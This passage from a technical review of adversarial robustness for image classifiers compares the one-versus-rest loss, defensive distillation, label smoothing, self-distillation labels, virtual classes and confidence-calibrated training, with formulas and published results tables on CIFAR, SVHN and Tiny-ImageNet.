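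Their remedy replaces cross-entropy on the hard images with a one-versus-rest loss, which asks a separate yes-or-no question about each class:

$$L_{OVR} = -z_y + \sum_k \log(1 + e^{z_k})$$

For the cat image with logits 5, 3 and eight zeros, the one-versus-rest loss is 8.6, while the cross-entropy is 0.17. Most of the 8.6 comes from the wrong classes, whose logits should be negative. Subtracting 4 from every logit lowers the one-versus-rest loss to 0.8 but doesn't change the cross-entropy or the logit margin.

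Kanai and colleagues proved that the one-versus-rest loss eventually makes logit margins twice as large as cross-entropy does, in a simplified setting where training updates the logits directly and starts them all at zero. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the margin $M$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-M}$, so after a long time $t$ the margin grows like $\log t$. Under the one-versus-rest loss, the gradient on each logit shrinks with the size of that logit alone. The true logit rises like $\log t$ and each wrong one falls like $-\log t$, so the margin grows like $2\log t$. Weighting the cross-entropy more heavily does not remove this difference in the long run. In real adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the ratio of the two margins was 1.87.

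Doubling the logit margin makes an image harder to attack only if the network's sensitivity does not double too. Kanai and colleagues therefore compared each margin with the slopes of the logits at the image, multiplied by the perturbation budget. By this estimate, their method left fewer images at risk than plain adversarial training. The estimate does not certify robustness, but methods that left more images at risk generally had lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

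The full method applies the new loss only to the images with the smallest logit margins in each batch. For the smaller CIFAR-10 network, these are 40% of the batch. Applying the loss to every image raised the training margins further but lowered robust accuracy on test images. The table gives AutoAttack results in percent at 8/255, as averages and standard deviations over three training runs.

| Images and network | Adversarial training | With one-versus-rest loss | Gain | TRADES | With one-versus-rest loss | Gain |
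|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 49.4 ± 0.3 | +1.4 | 48.8 ± 0.3 | 49.8 ± 0.1 | +1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, wide 34-layer | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 53.1 ± 0.2 | +1.2 | 52.9 ± 0.3 | 53.3 ± 0.1 | +0.4 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.6 ± 0.4 | 48.5 ± 0.4 | +2.9 | 49.4 ± 0.3 | 49.87 ± 0.02 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.7 ± 0.3 | 24.3 ± 0.2 | +0.6 | 23.2 ± 0.1 | 24.61 ± 0.07 | +1.4 |

This is the best evidence that a separation term can improve adversarial training, because Kanai and colleagues trained both the baseline and their own models, repeated the runs and used AutoAttack. They report statistically significant gains over plain adversarial training. Clean accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in those four comparisons. However, they also designed the method they were testing, and three runs give only a rough idea of the variation.

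The gain also holds with stronger training recipes. With adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to tolerate small changes to its own weights, the one-versus-rest loss raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.0% to 56.0%. With a million extra images from a generative model, the loss raised accuracy from 59.3% to 60.9%. The extra images made a much larger difference, since the same kind of training without them reached 51.9% on a slightly larger network.

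## Do softer training labels make a classifier robust?

Softer training labels make logit margins smaller, whereas the one-versus-rest loss improves adversarial training by making them larger. A one-hot label gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, so the cross-entropy keeps falling as the logit margin grows. A soft label moves some of that probability to the other classes, so the loss is lowest at a moderate margin. Several groups proposed soft labels as a defence that needs little or no extra computation. Soft labels alone produced large gains in early tests, but these gains mostly disappeared in better tests. Soft labels raise robust accuracy by about one percentage point when added to adversarial training.

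### Defensive distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small network to reproduce the probabilities of a larger one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by letting a network learn from the probabilities of another network of the same design:

1. Train a first network on one-hot labels, dividing its logits by a high temperature $T$ before softmax.
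2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and store its probabilities.
3. Train a second network on the stored probabilities, again at temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The stored probabilities show, for example, that a particular cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. Papernot and colleagues expected this extra information to make the classifier smoother, meaning that its output changes less when the image changes.

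"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" tests distillation against an attack that changes a limited number of pixel values by a fixed amount until the network returns a chosen wrong class. Distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It also shrank the gradients that the attack relies on by a factor of up to $10^{30}$.

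Changing the temperature in the last step can produce a reduction of this size. Suppose the second network has learned logits for the cat image that, after division by $T = 20$, are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for the rest. The undivided logits are then 100, 60 and 0. During training "dog" had a probability of 0.11, but at a temperature of 1 its probability is $e^{-40}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. The gradients of the probabilities shrink with it. Widening the gap between the "cat" and "dog" logits by another 69 would shrink them by a further factor of $10^{30}$. Resetting the temperature does not move the decision boundary, but it leaves almost no usable gradient for an attack that chooses pixels by their effect on the probabilities.

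Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack avoids the problem by working on the logit margin. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) lists defensive distillation among the defences that this attack reportedly defeats, and notes that distillation can be seen as a case of gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) says more directly that the attack broke defensive distillation.

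### How label smoothing limits the logit gap

Label smoothing needs no first network. With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, it replaces the one-hot label $y$ with

$$y_k^{LS} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the true class gets 0.91 and each other class 0.01. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrote the cross-entropy in terms of the gaps $M_i = z_y - z_i$ between the true class's logit and each of the others:

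$$L = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i \ne y} M_i + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-M_i}\Big)$$

The right-hand term is the ordinary cross-entropy, which always falls as the gaps grow, though more and more slowly. The left-hand term rises steadily with the gaps. The two balance when the network's probabilities equal the smoothed label, which happens when every gap is

$$M = \log\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K}$$

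For $\alpha = 0.1$, the gap is $\log 91$, or about 4.5. The table compares the calculated gap with the range of logits that Fu and colleagues observed in trained ten-class networks.

| Smoothing factor $\alpha$ | Label for true class | Label for each other class | Gap with the lowest loss | Observed logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | unlimited | −5 to 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.5 | −0.55 to 4.5 |
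| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.4 | −0.30 to 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 |

A network can fit smoothed labels by scaling down its last layer, which leaves every input margin unchanged. Any gain in robustness must therefore come from another change that the labels cause during training.

Goibert and Dohmatob argue that there is such a change, building on a 2018 paper by Shafahi and colleagues. That paper asked whether label smoothing and logit squeezing, a penalty on large logits, could replace adversarial training. By the same linear estimate that the large margin loss uses, an l-infinity attack can make class $k$ overtake the true class $y$ when

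$$\epsilon \ge \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k\|_1}$$

Smoothing reduces the denominator, so Goibert and Dohmatob conclude that the attacker needs a larger budget. However, their printed condition has a 1 in the numerator instead of the logit gap. Smoothing also reduces this gap, so the required budget does not necessarily grow.

### Large gains that better attacks removed

Goibert and Dohmatob tested four kinds of label smoothing, which differ in how they redistribute the probability taken from the true class. Boltzmann smoothing gives most of it to the classes with the lowest predicted probability. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had 89.7% clean accuracy, compared with 88.6% after ordinary training. Under an iterated fast gradient sign attack with perturbations of up to 0.05 (about 13/255), its accuracy was 26.5%, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary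 network. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the smoothed network had 23.1% accuracy and the ordinary one had 1.5%.

Other details in the same paper weaken these results. The DeepFool attack reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 3.2%, slightly below the ordinary network's 3.6%. According to a footnote, the Carlini-Wagner attack ran for too few iterations on this network, and more iterations would have broken it. Goibert and Dohmatob did not adversarially train a version of this network because it would have taken too long, so the experiment has no robust baseline.

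Fu and colleagues found an even larger apparent gain. They trained a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with smoothing factors up to 0.9. Accuracy under PGD became substantial once the factor exceeded 0.3 and was highest at 0.9. To investigate the gain, they compared the network trained at 0.9 with an adversarially trained one. The table gives their accuracy in percent for perturbations of size 8/255.

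| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 67.17 | 56.88 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01 | 52.32 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83 | 51.24 |
| PGD on the logit margin, 20 steps | 74.10 | 50.73 |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.02 | 50.34 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| Output-diversified start, 20 restarts | 0.15 | 49.13 |
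| PGD perturbations made on an ordinary network | 8.15 | 85.15 |

Even the standard PGD results contain a warning sign, since one large step did more damage than 20 small ones. MultiTargeted aims at a different wrong class in each restart. The attack with output-diversified starts first moves the image to points where the logits vary widely, and it reduced accuracy to almost zero. None of these attacks changed the adversarially trained network's result by more than a few points.

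Flat probabilities can interfere with a cross-entropy attack, but they cannot be the whole explanation here, because PGD on the logit margin did no better. Fu and colleagues suggest that following the gradient near the image often leads to a point where the loss stops rising while the classifier's answer is still correct. Larger steps and distant starting points help the attack move past such points. In a separate l2 test with the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy was 37.8% when the search started from the photograph and 8.5% when it started from a black image. Fu and colleagues say they did not find the underlying reason for this behaviour.

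They nevertheless recommend label smoothing for a modest defence that can be added quickly and with little compute. The last row of the table is a strong argument against this. An attacker can train an ordinary network, run plain PGD on it, and use the resulting images to reduce the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.15% without seeing its weights.

Logit pairing has a similar history. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between a network's logits for clean and perturbed images, and the network can lower that penalty by shrinking all its logits. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye re-tested the method in 2018, as did Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues in *Logit pairing methods can fool gradient-based attacks*, and both groups found much less robustness than its designers had claimed. Pairing combined with multi-step adversarial training gives a robust network, but the adversarial training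 may account for all of the robustness. In Pang and colleagues' tests of hypersphere embedding, pairing did slightly worse than adversarial training alone.

### Why a one-hot label may be wrong for a perturbed image

Softer labels might solve a problem in adversarial training called robust overfitting. Late in training, robust accuracy on test images often falls while clean accuracy stays level or rises. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.81% at its best point to 43.19% at the end, while its clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 83.77%. The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the network that did best on held-out images.

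Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the problem to the labels. A perturbed cat image keeps the label of the clean photograph, "cat" with a probability of 1, even though the attack has added some of the features that networks use to recognise dogs. A person still sees a cat, so the class is correct and only the certainty is in question. To bring the cross-entropy close to zero, the network has to be almost certain of the label for every perturbation within the budget, even when the cat is unusual and already resembles a dog. If it cannot learn a general rule that achieves this, it can still memorise the labels of individual training images, but that does not help it classify new ones.

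Wu and colleagues looked for evidence for softer labels in the outputs of trained networks. Their adversarially trained network spread its probabilities widely on both clean and perturbed images, and attacks changed its probabilities much less than an ordinary network's. They concluded that training labels should be similarly soft and that all images within the perturbation budget of an original image should share one label. The observation alone doesn't establish this, since low confidence could simply result from training on difficult images. A direct test is to change the labels and measure robust accuracy.

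### Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification

Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same probability. Wu and colleagues' method, Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR), gives more probability to the classes that an image resembles. It bases these probabilities on the outputs of a slowly changing copy of the network being trained, so it doesn't need a pretrained teacher.

1. After each update, move the copy's weights a little towards the current network's: $\theta_t \leftarrow \gamma\theta_t + (1-\gamma)\theta_s$, where $\theta_s$ are the current weights and $\gamma$ is close to 1.
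2. Run the copy on the clean image, divide its logits by a temperature $\tau$ and apply softmax to get the probabilities $P_t$.
3. Choose how far to trust the copy. The trust $\lambda$ rises during training, and for an image that the copy misclassifies, the method subtracts the amount $d$ by which the copy prefers its wrong answer to the true class. This gives $\lambda_i = \lambda - d$, or zero if the result is negative.
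4. Mix the copy's probabilities with the one-hot label: $P = \lambda_i P_t + (1-\lambda_i)\,y$.
5. Use $P$ in place of the one-hot label, both to generate the perturbation and to train on the perturbed image.

On CIFAR-10, $\tau$ falls from 2.5 to 2 and $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95. Both follow a smooth curve, which is why the method's name includes "annealing". Suppose the copy gives the cat image logits of 5, 3 and eight zeros. With the initial settings, the label is 0.58 for "cat", 0.12 for "dog" and 0.04 for each other class. With the final settings, it is 0.52, 0.17 and 0.04. As the copy becomes more reliable, the label gives more weight to the image's resemblance to a dog.

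The correction in the third step ensures that the true class has the highest probability in the label. Suppose that late in training, the copy gives an image of a cat 0.5 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". Without the correction, the label would be 0.48 for "dog" and 0.34 for "cat", which would train the classifier toward the wrong answer. With the correction, $\lambda_i$ falls from 0.95 to 0.75 because the gap $d$ between the copy's two probabilities is 0.2, and the label becomes 0.48 for "cat" and 0.38 for "dog". In general, when $\lambda_i$ is positive, the true class leads the copy's wrong choice by $(1-\lambda)(1+d) + d^2$, which is always positive. When $\lambda_i$ is zero, the label is one-hot.

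The table gives Wu and colleagues' AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 at 8/255, in percent. "Best" is the network that early stopping selects.

| Images | Labels | Best | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot | 48.81 | 43.19 | 5.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | ADR | 50.38 | 47.18 | 3.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | One-hot | 24.95 | 19.66 | 5.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | ADR | 26.87 | 24.23 | 2.64 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | One-hot | 18.06 | 15.86 | 2.20 |
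| Tiny-ImageNet | ADR | 19.46 | 18.83 | 0.63 |

The softer labels at least halve the late decline on two of the three datasets but do not eliminate it on any. This suggests that labels are not the only cause of robust overfitting, although ADR's labels may still be far from ideal. With early stopping, they gain 1.4 to 1.9 points. Adding ADR to TRADES gains 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, 1.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet.

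Some of ADR's benefit overlaps with that of other methods. The copy is an average of the network's weights over time, which is often more robust than the network itself, whatever labels it was trained on. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the averaged network had 49.93% robust accuracy with one-hot labels and 50.85% with ADR. With a wide 34-layer network, the difference was only 0.13 points (53.97% and 54.10%). Adding adversarial weight perturbation raised these figures to 55.01% and 55.26%, but clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower with ADR. More of the gain remained on CIFAR-100, where ADR added 1.1 points to the small network and 0.9 to the wide one when both used averaging and weight perturbation. Wu and colleagues did not tune their settings for the wide network, so their results may understate ADR's benefit there.

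*LTD* (Chen and Lee, 2021) had already proposed low-temperature distillation as a form of adversarial training that avoids gradient masking. Wu and colleagues list its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 30.59% with the wide design. Their own network, trained on one-hot labels with averaging and weight perturbation, reached 30.73%, so soft labels may contribute little to a soft-label method's good score.

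### Heavy smoothing with one-step adversarial training

Smoothing can also make a weak form of adversarial training look strong. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a deliberately flawed method, Mask-AT. It adds random noise of up to six times the perturbation budget to each pixel value, takes one fast gradient sign step, clips the result back to the budget and trains on it with a smoothed label. If the gradient step is as large as the budget, the noise alone determines where at least two thirds of the values end up, because a value that the noise moves by more than twice the budget is clipped to the same edge whichever way the step goes. The network therefore trains largely on random noise.

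A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without label smoothing had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD, which correctly showed that it was not robust. As Naseer and colleagues increased the smoothing, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 75%. At that level of smoothing, the training label assigned a probability of 0.25 to the true class and 0.083 to each other class.

Their attack reveals the masking by using a second network without masked gradients, such as an ordinary one. It rewards perturbations that turn the target network's logits away from its logits for the clean image and towards the second network's logits for the perturbed image. It also uses the second network's logits to rescale the target's before computing the cross-entropy. The table gives accuracy in percent at 8/255 for wide networks, all trained with heavy smoothing.

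| Training method | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, guided attack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.8 | 44.7 | 25.6 | 23.4 |
| TRADES | 53.1 | 51.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| Feature scattering | 68.6 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial vertex mixup | 70.4 | 46.4 | 43.2 | 1.9 |
| Mask-AT | 72.9 | 29.7 | 39.5 | 1.6 |

Two other defences, feature scattering (2019) and adversarial vertex mixup (2020), also combine one-step perturbations with smoothed labels. Both resemble Mask-AT under PGD, and on CIFAR-100 both collapse as it does. Naseer and colleagues note that these defences generally pass the usual checks for gradient masking, such as whether iterative attacks beat one-step attacks. Comparing two losses would have revealed the problem on CIFAR-100, where the feature-scattering network kept 44.8% accuracy under an Auto-PGD attack with cross-entropy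 but only 3.0% with the DLR loss.

Training against ten-step attacks removed most of the masking, even with the same noise and smoothing. A multi-step attack can find many of the perturbations that a single step misses, so the network has to classify the perturbed images correctly instead of just making the perturbations harder to find.

### How much smoothing helps adversarial training?

According to Naseer and colleagues, Pang and colleagues found that moderate label smoothing improves the robustness of adversarial training and excessive smoothing reduces it. Naseer and colleagues give their own example of harm: the accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 under the guided attack fell from 52.8% without smoothing to 51.9% with a smoothing factor of 0.5. However, their tables include six such comparisons across three datasets, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.9 points in the other five. Differences this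 small could be chance, so the results establish neither harm nor benefit from a smoothing factor of 0.5.

*Training Deep Neural Networks with Virtual Smoothing Classes* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports its best results with even heavier smoothing. A factor of 0.7 raised the robust accuracy of a wide, adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 from 51.88% to 52.79%, and a factor of 0.6 raised it from 28.13% to 28.68% on CIFAR-100. Because these are the best results from a range of factors, the comparison slightly favours smoothing. How much smoothing is too much evidently depends on the network and the training method.

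One method adds virtual classes to the network, usually as many as there are real ones, and moves a share $\alpha$ of the true class's label probability to them. With ten real classes, ten virtual ones and $\alpha = 0.9$, the label is 0.1 for the true class, 0.09 for each virtual class and zero for each wrong real class. After training, the classifier ignores the virtual logits and applies softmax to the ten real ones, so its confidence can still approach 1.

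AutoAttack needs an adjustment for such a network because its targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. The training labels give more weight to the virtual classes than to the wrong real ones, so many or all of those nine are probably classes the classifier can never return. Zhou and colleagues recognised the problem and extended the attack to all 19 alternatives. The table gives their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent.

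| Training method | One-hot labels | Virtual classes, standard AutoAttack | Virtual classes, extended AutoAttack | Apparent gain | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.88 | 54.72 | 53.16 | 2.84 | 1.28 |
| TRADES | 54.01 | 57.11 | 54.80 | 3.10 | 0.79 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 56.20 | 60.68 | 57.34 | 4.48 | 1.14 |
| Training with 500,000 extra images | 59.57 | 62.24 | 59.94 | 2.67 | 0.37 |

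Between 55% and 86% of each apparent gain disappeared once the attack targeted every class. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is not ordinary gradient masking, because the virtual classes merely force an attacker to use more computation. That distinction doesn't matter when measuring robust accuracy, since the adversarial examples exist either way. An attacker could also delete the virtual logits before starting, which would remove the decoys without changing any of the classifier's predictions.

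The gains that remain on CIFAR-10 are about as large as those of ADR. Virtual classes beat plain label smoothing by 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 points on CIFAR-100. Both differences are smaller than the variation Kanai and colleagues measured between repeated runs on CIFAR-10 with the same wide design, so neither is good evidence that virtual classes improve on plain label smoothing.

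## Can a classifier be trained to lose confidence as an image is perturbed?

Soft labels lower a network's confidence on every image. A more selective approach keeps confidence high on ordinary photographs and lowers it only on perturbed ones. The classifier may then label a perturbed photograph of a cat "dog", as long as its confidence is low enough for the surrounding system to reject the answer. An attacker needs a perturbation that changes the answer and leaves the network confident in the new one.

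### What adversarial training already does to confidence

Ordinary adversarial training makes confident mistakes rarer than other mistakes. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, derived this from the training loss. Suppose some permitted perturbation gives a wrong class a probability of at least $p$. The true class then has at most $1-p$, so the cross-entropy there is at least $-\log(1-p)$. If the worst-case loss averages $\bar L$ over all images, the share $q$ of images with such a perturbation satisfies

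$$q \le \frac{\bar L}{-\log(1-p)}$$

If the average worst-case loss is 0.5, at most 11% of images can be misclassified with a confidence of 0.99. At most 72% can be misclassified at any confidence, and Wu and colleagues proved that the loss alone cannot give a tighter limit. Low confidence may therefore still reveal the mistakes of a network that has only partly learned to resist attacks.

They tested this on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, using 1,000 images that it classified correctly. Their attack maximised the probability of each wrong class in turn, with ten random starts, and kept the most confident mistake. The percentages in the table are out of these 1,000 images.

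| Budget (l-infinity) | Confidence required | Wrong answers without refusal | Wrong answers accepted | Clean images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.90 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 86.7 |
| 0.010 | 0.99 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| 0.020 | 0.90 | 21.7 | 14.7 | 90.0 |
| 0.020 | 0.99 | 21.7 | 3.8 | 75.4 |
| 0.030 | 0.90 | 34.7 | 29.7 | 90.0 |
| 0.030 | 0.99 | 34.7 | 16.0 | 76.5 |

Refusal works well at a budget of 0.010 but poorly at 0.030, which is close to the usual 8/255. At 0.030, the stricter threshold removes about half of the mistakes but also refuses almost a quarter of the clean images. The attack probably also missed many mistakes, because AutoAttack's figures for the network of Mądry and colleagues imply that about half of its correct answers fail at 8/255, compared with 34.7% here. For an ordinarily trained network, refusal was almost useless even at 0.010, since 98.9% of the images still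 had a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.99.

Wu and colleagues concluded that requiring a classifier to be confident and correct for all perturbations of size up to 0.03 is too demanding. They suggested requiring this only within a small radius, such as 0.01, and training the classifier to have low confidence beyond it.

### Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, built a training method on a similar idea. Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training (CCAT) treats each batch as follows:

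1. Train on half of the images as they are, with one-hot labels.
2. For every other image, search within the budget for the perturbation $\delta$ that gives any wrong class the highest probability.
3. Compute a weight from the size of that perturbation: $\lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min(1, \|\delta\|_\infty/\epsilon)\right)^{\rho}$.
4. Train on the perturbed image with a label that mixes the one-hot label $y$ with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes: $\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\, y + (1-\lambda(\delta))\,\frac{1}{K}$.

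Stutz and colleagues set $\rho$ to 10, so the label softens quickly as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, a perturbation at 1% of the budget gives the true class a target of 0.91. At 10% of the budget the target is $0.9^{10} + (1 - 0.9^{10})/10$, or about 0.41. At half the budget it is 0.101, almost the 0.1 of a uniform guess. Label smoothing, by contrast, uses the same mixture for every image.

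The search in step 2 differs from ordinary PGD because an attack on a system that can refuse to answer succeeds only if the wrong answer is confident. Suppose the system requires a confidence of 0.6, and one perturbation of a cat image gives "cat" a probability of 0.05 and each other class about 0.106. The cross-entropy, which ordinary PGD maximizes, is high at 3.0, but the system refuses to answer. Another perturbation gives "dog" 0.65 and "cat" 0.30. The cross-entropy is only 1.2, yet the system answers "dog".

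Stutz and colleagues expected flat probabilities to carry over to perturbations not used in training. Adversarial training trains a network to be nearly certain up to the edge of the perturbation budget but sets no target beyond it, and attackers often find adversarial examples just outside. A CCAT network should already assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes at the edge, and nothing in its training pushes its confidence back up further out.

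They also proved that CCAT can avoid a conflict between accuracy and robustness. In their example, the only two possible inputs are the numbers 0 and $\epsilon$, which belong to different classes. Adversarial training trains the classifier to be certain of both classes at both points, so the best classifier always predicts the more common class. CCAT instead gives the two classes equal probability in the labels for perturbed inputs. Only the clean labels then favor one class over the other, and the best classifier makes no errors on clean inputs. But an attacker can still turn one input exactly into the other, and any confidence threshold that lets the original through also lets the copy through, so the example shows a gain in accuracy but not in robustness.

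### Counting errors when the classifier may refuse

Rejecting enough images can hide any number of errors, so Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold using clean images alone. They chose the threshold that keeps 99% of correctly classified clean images, measured on 1,000 held-out images. For the CCAT network trained on house numbers (SVHN), this threshold was about 0.6.

They then defined robust error after rejection as

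$$\frac{\text{images with an accepted, misclassified version within the budget}}{\text{images with any accepted version within the budget}}$$

The unaltered image counts as one of the versions. Suppose 95 of 100 images have at least one accepted version, and 38 of these have an accepted version that the classifier mislabels. The robust error is then 38/95, or 40%. With a threshold of zero, the measure is the usual robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.

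An attack that only causes a refusal does not add to the numerator, so a system that answered every clean image correctly and refused every altered one would have a robust error of zero.

### What Stutz and colleagues found

The table shows the percentage error after rejection, at the threshold that keeps 99% of correct clean answers. All the adversarially trained networks were trained only on l-infinity perturbations with a budget of 0.03. "Half" means half of each training batch was perturbed, as in CCAT, and "full" means all of it was. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the l0 budget is the maximum number of pixels that may change.

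| Images and training | No attack | l-infinity 0.03 | l-infinity 0.06 | l2, 2 | l1, 24 | l0, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 2.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.7 |
| SVHN, adversarial, half | 2.5 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 73.6 |
| SVHN, adversarial, full | 4.6 | 48.3 | 87.1 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 89.4 |
| SVHN, CCAT | 2.1 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 31.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 7.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.7 |
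| CIFAR-10, adversarial, half | 15.5 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, full | 18.3 | 59.9 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 6.7 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 13.2 | 43.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 96.9 | 36.9 |

On SVHN, CCAT has the lowest error in every column. The largest differences are on perturbations that none of the networks were trained on. In the l2 norm, for example, CCAT's error is 29.0%, compared with 99.5% for full adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, CCAT has higher error than adversarial training at the budget used in training (68.4% against 59.9%), and at double that budget its error is 92.4%. TRADES has much lower error than CCAT at both l-infinity budgets, although the TRADES network has about ten times as many weights. CCAT's most dependable benefit on CIFAR-10 is clean accuracy. Without any refusals, its clean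 error is 10.1%, compared with 8.3% for ordinary training and 19.4% for full adversarial training.

To measure these errors, Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and kept the most confident mistake for each image. Their own version of PGD maximises wrong-class confidence for 1,000 steps, taking a step only if it improves the result and otherwise reducing the step size. On SVHN, the best single run against CCAT started from the unaltered image and produced an error of 23.6%. The next best run produced 13.7%, but all the runs combined produced 39.1%. Against half-batch adversarial training, the best run produced 52.1% and all the runs combined produced 56.0%.

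Stutz and colleagues read this as a sign that CCAT is harder to attack. But if different runs keep succeeding on different images, further runs would probably succeed on more. The measured 39.1% therefore probably underestimates the true error by more than the 56.0% does.

The table shows that some of the tests missed mistakes. Changing every colour value by 0.03 gives an l2 length of 1.66, so every perturbation within the l-infinity budget of 0.03 is also within the l2 budget of 2. The l2 error should therefore be at least about as high as the l-infinity error, but for CCAT it is ten points lower on SVHN and sixteen lower on CIFAR-10. The l-infinity results imply true l2 errors of at least about 38% on SVHN and 65% on CIFAR-10, even after allowing for images that drop out of the count because the network refuses every version. If the true figure on SVHN were 38%, CCAT would still be well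 ahead of adversarial training under l2 attack, but its lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 mostly disappears.

### An independent test on CIFAR-10

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained CCAT with its published code while testing their own method. They used a ResNet-18 and a looser threshold, which allows the system to refuse up to 5% of correct answers. The table gives the percentage of accepted answers that were correct. "Rectified" is their method.

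| Training | Basis for refusal | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, l2 128/255 | Multi-target, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Confidence | 86.52 | 57.30 | 34.77 | 69.10 | – |
| Adversarial | Rectified | 86.91 | 58.21 | 35.32 | 70.24 | 56.18 |
| TRADES | Confidence | 86.07 | 57.62 | 37.55 | 67.88 | 53.69 |
| TRADES | Rectified | 86.47 | 58.52 | 38.06 | 68.97 | 54.83 |
| CCAT | Confidence | 92.44 | 51.68 | 45.12 | 67.07 | 34.21 |
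| CCAT | Rectified | 94.12 | 53.89 | 48.02 | 67.98 | 36.48 |

Targeting each wrong class in turn lowered CCAT's accuracy from 51.68% to 34.21%, while TRADES lost only four points. These attacks were designed to change the label without regard to keeping confidence high, so an adaptive attack might lower CCAT's accuracy further. The 34.21% is close to the 31.6% accuracy implied by the original paper's 68.4% error at nearly the same budget. The original paper's weak CIFAR-10 result at the trained budget has therefore held up.

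CCAT appears to lead at 16/255, with 45.12%, but the confidence-seeking attacks of Stutz and colleagues had already cut a CCAT network to 7.6% at a slightly smaller budget of 0.06. The networks and thresholds differ, though the most likely reason for the large gap is that the 45.12% was measured with PGD that attacked only the label.

AutoAttack can be even more misleading when a classifier may refuse to classify an image, because it returns the original photograph whenever it fails to change the label and does not search for confident mistakes. An adversarially trained network with the rectified rule had 48.62% accuracy under AutoAttack without refusals and 84.32% when refusals were allowed. The same kind of network had 56.18% accuracy under the multi-target attack.

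In both papers, CCAT also did well on images with blur, noise, fog and similar faults. In the test by Pang and colleagues, for example, its accuracy on foggy images was 76.3%, compared with 63.5% for TRADES. These figures count only accepted answers, so part of CCAT's advantage may come from refusing more images.

### Predicting whether the answer is right

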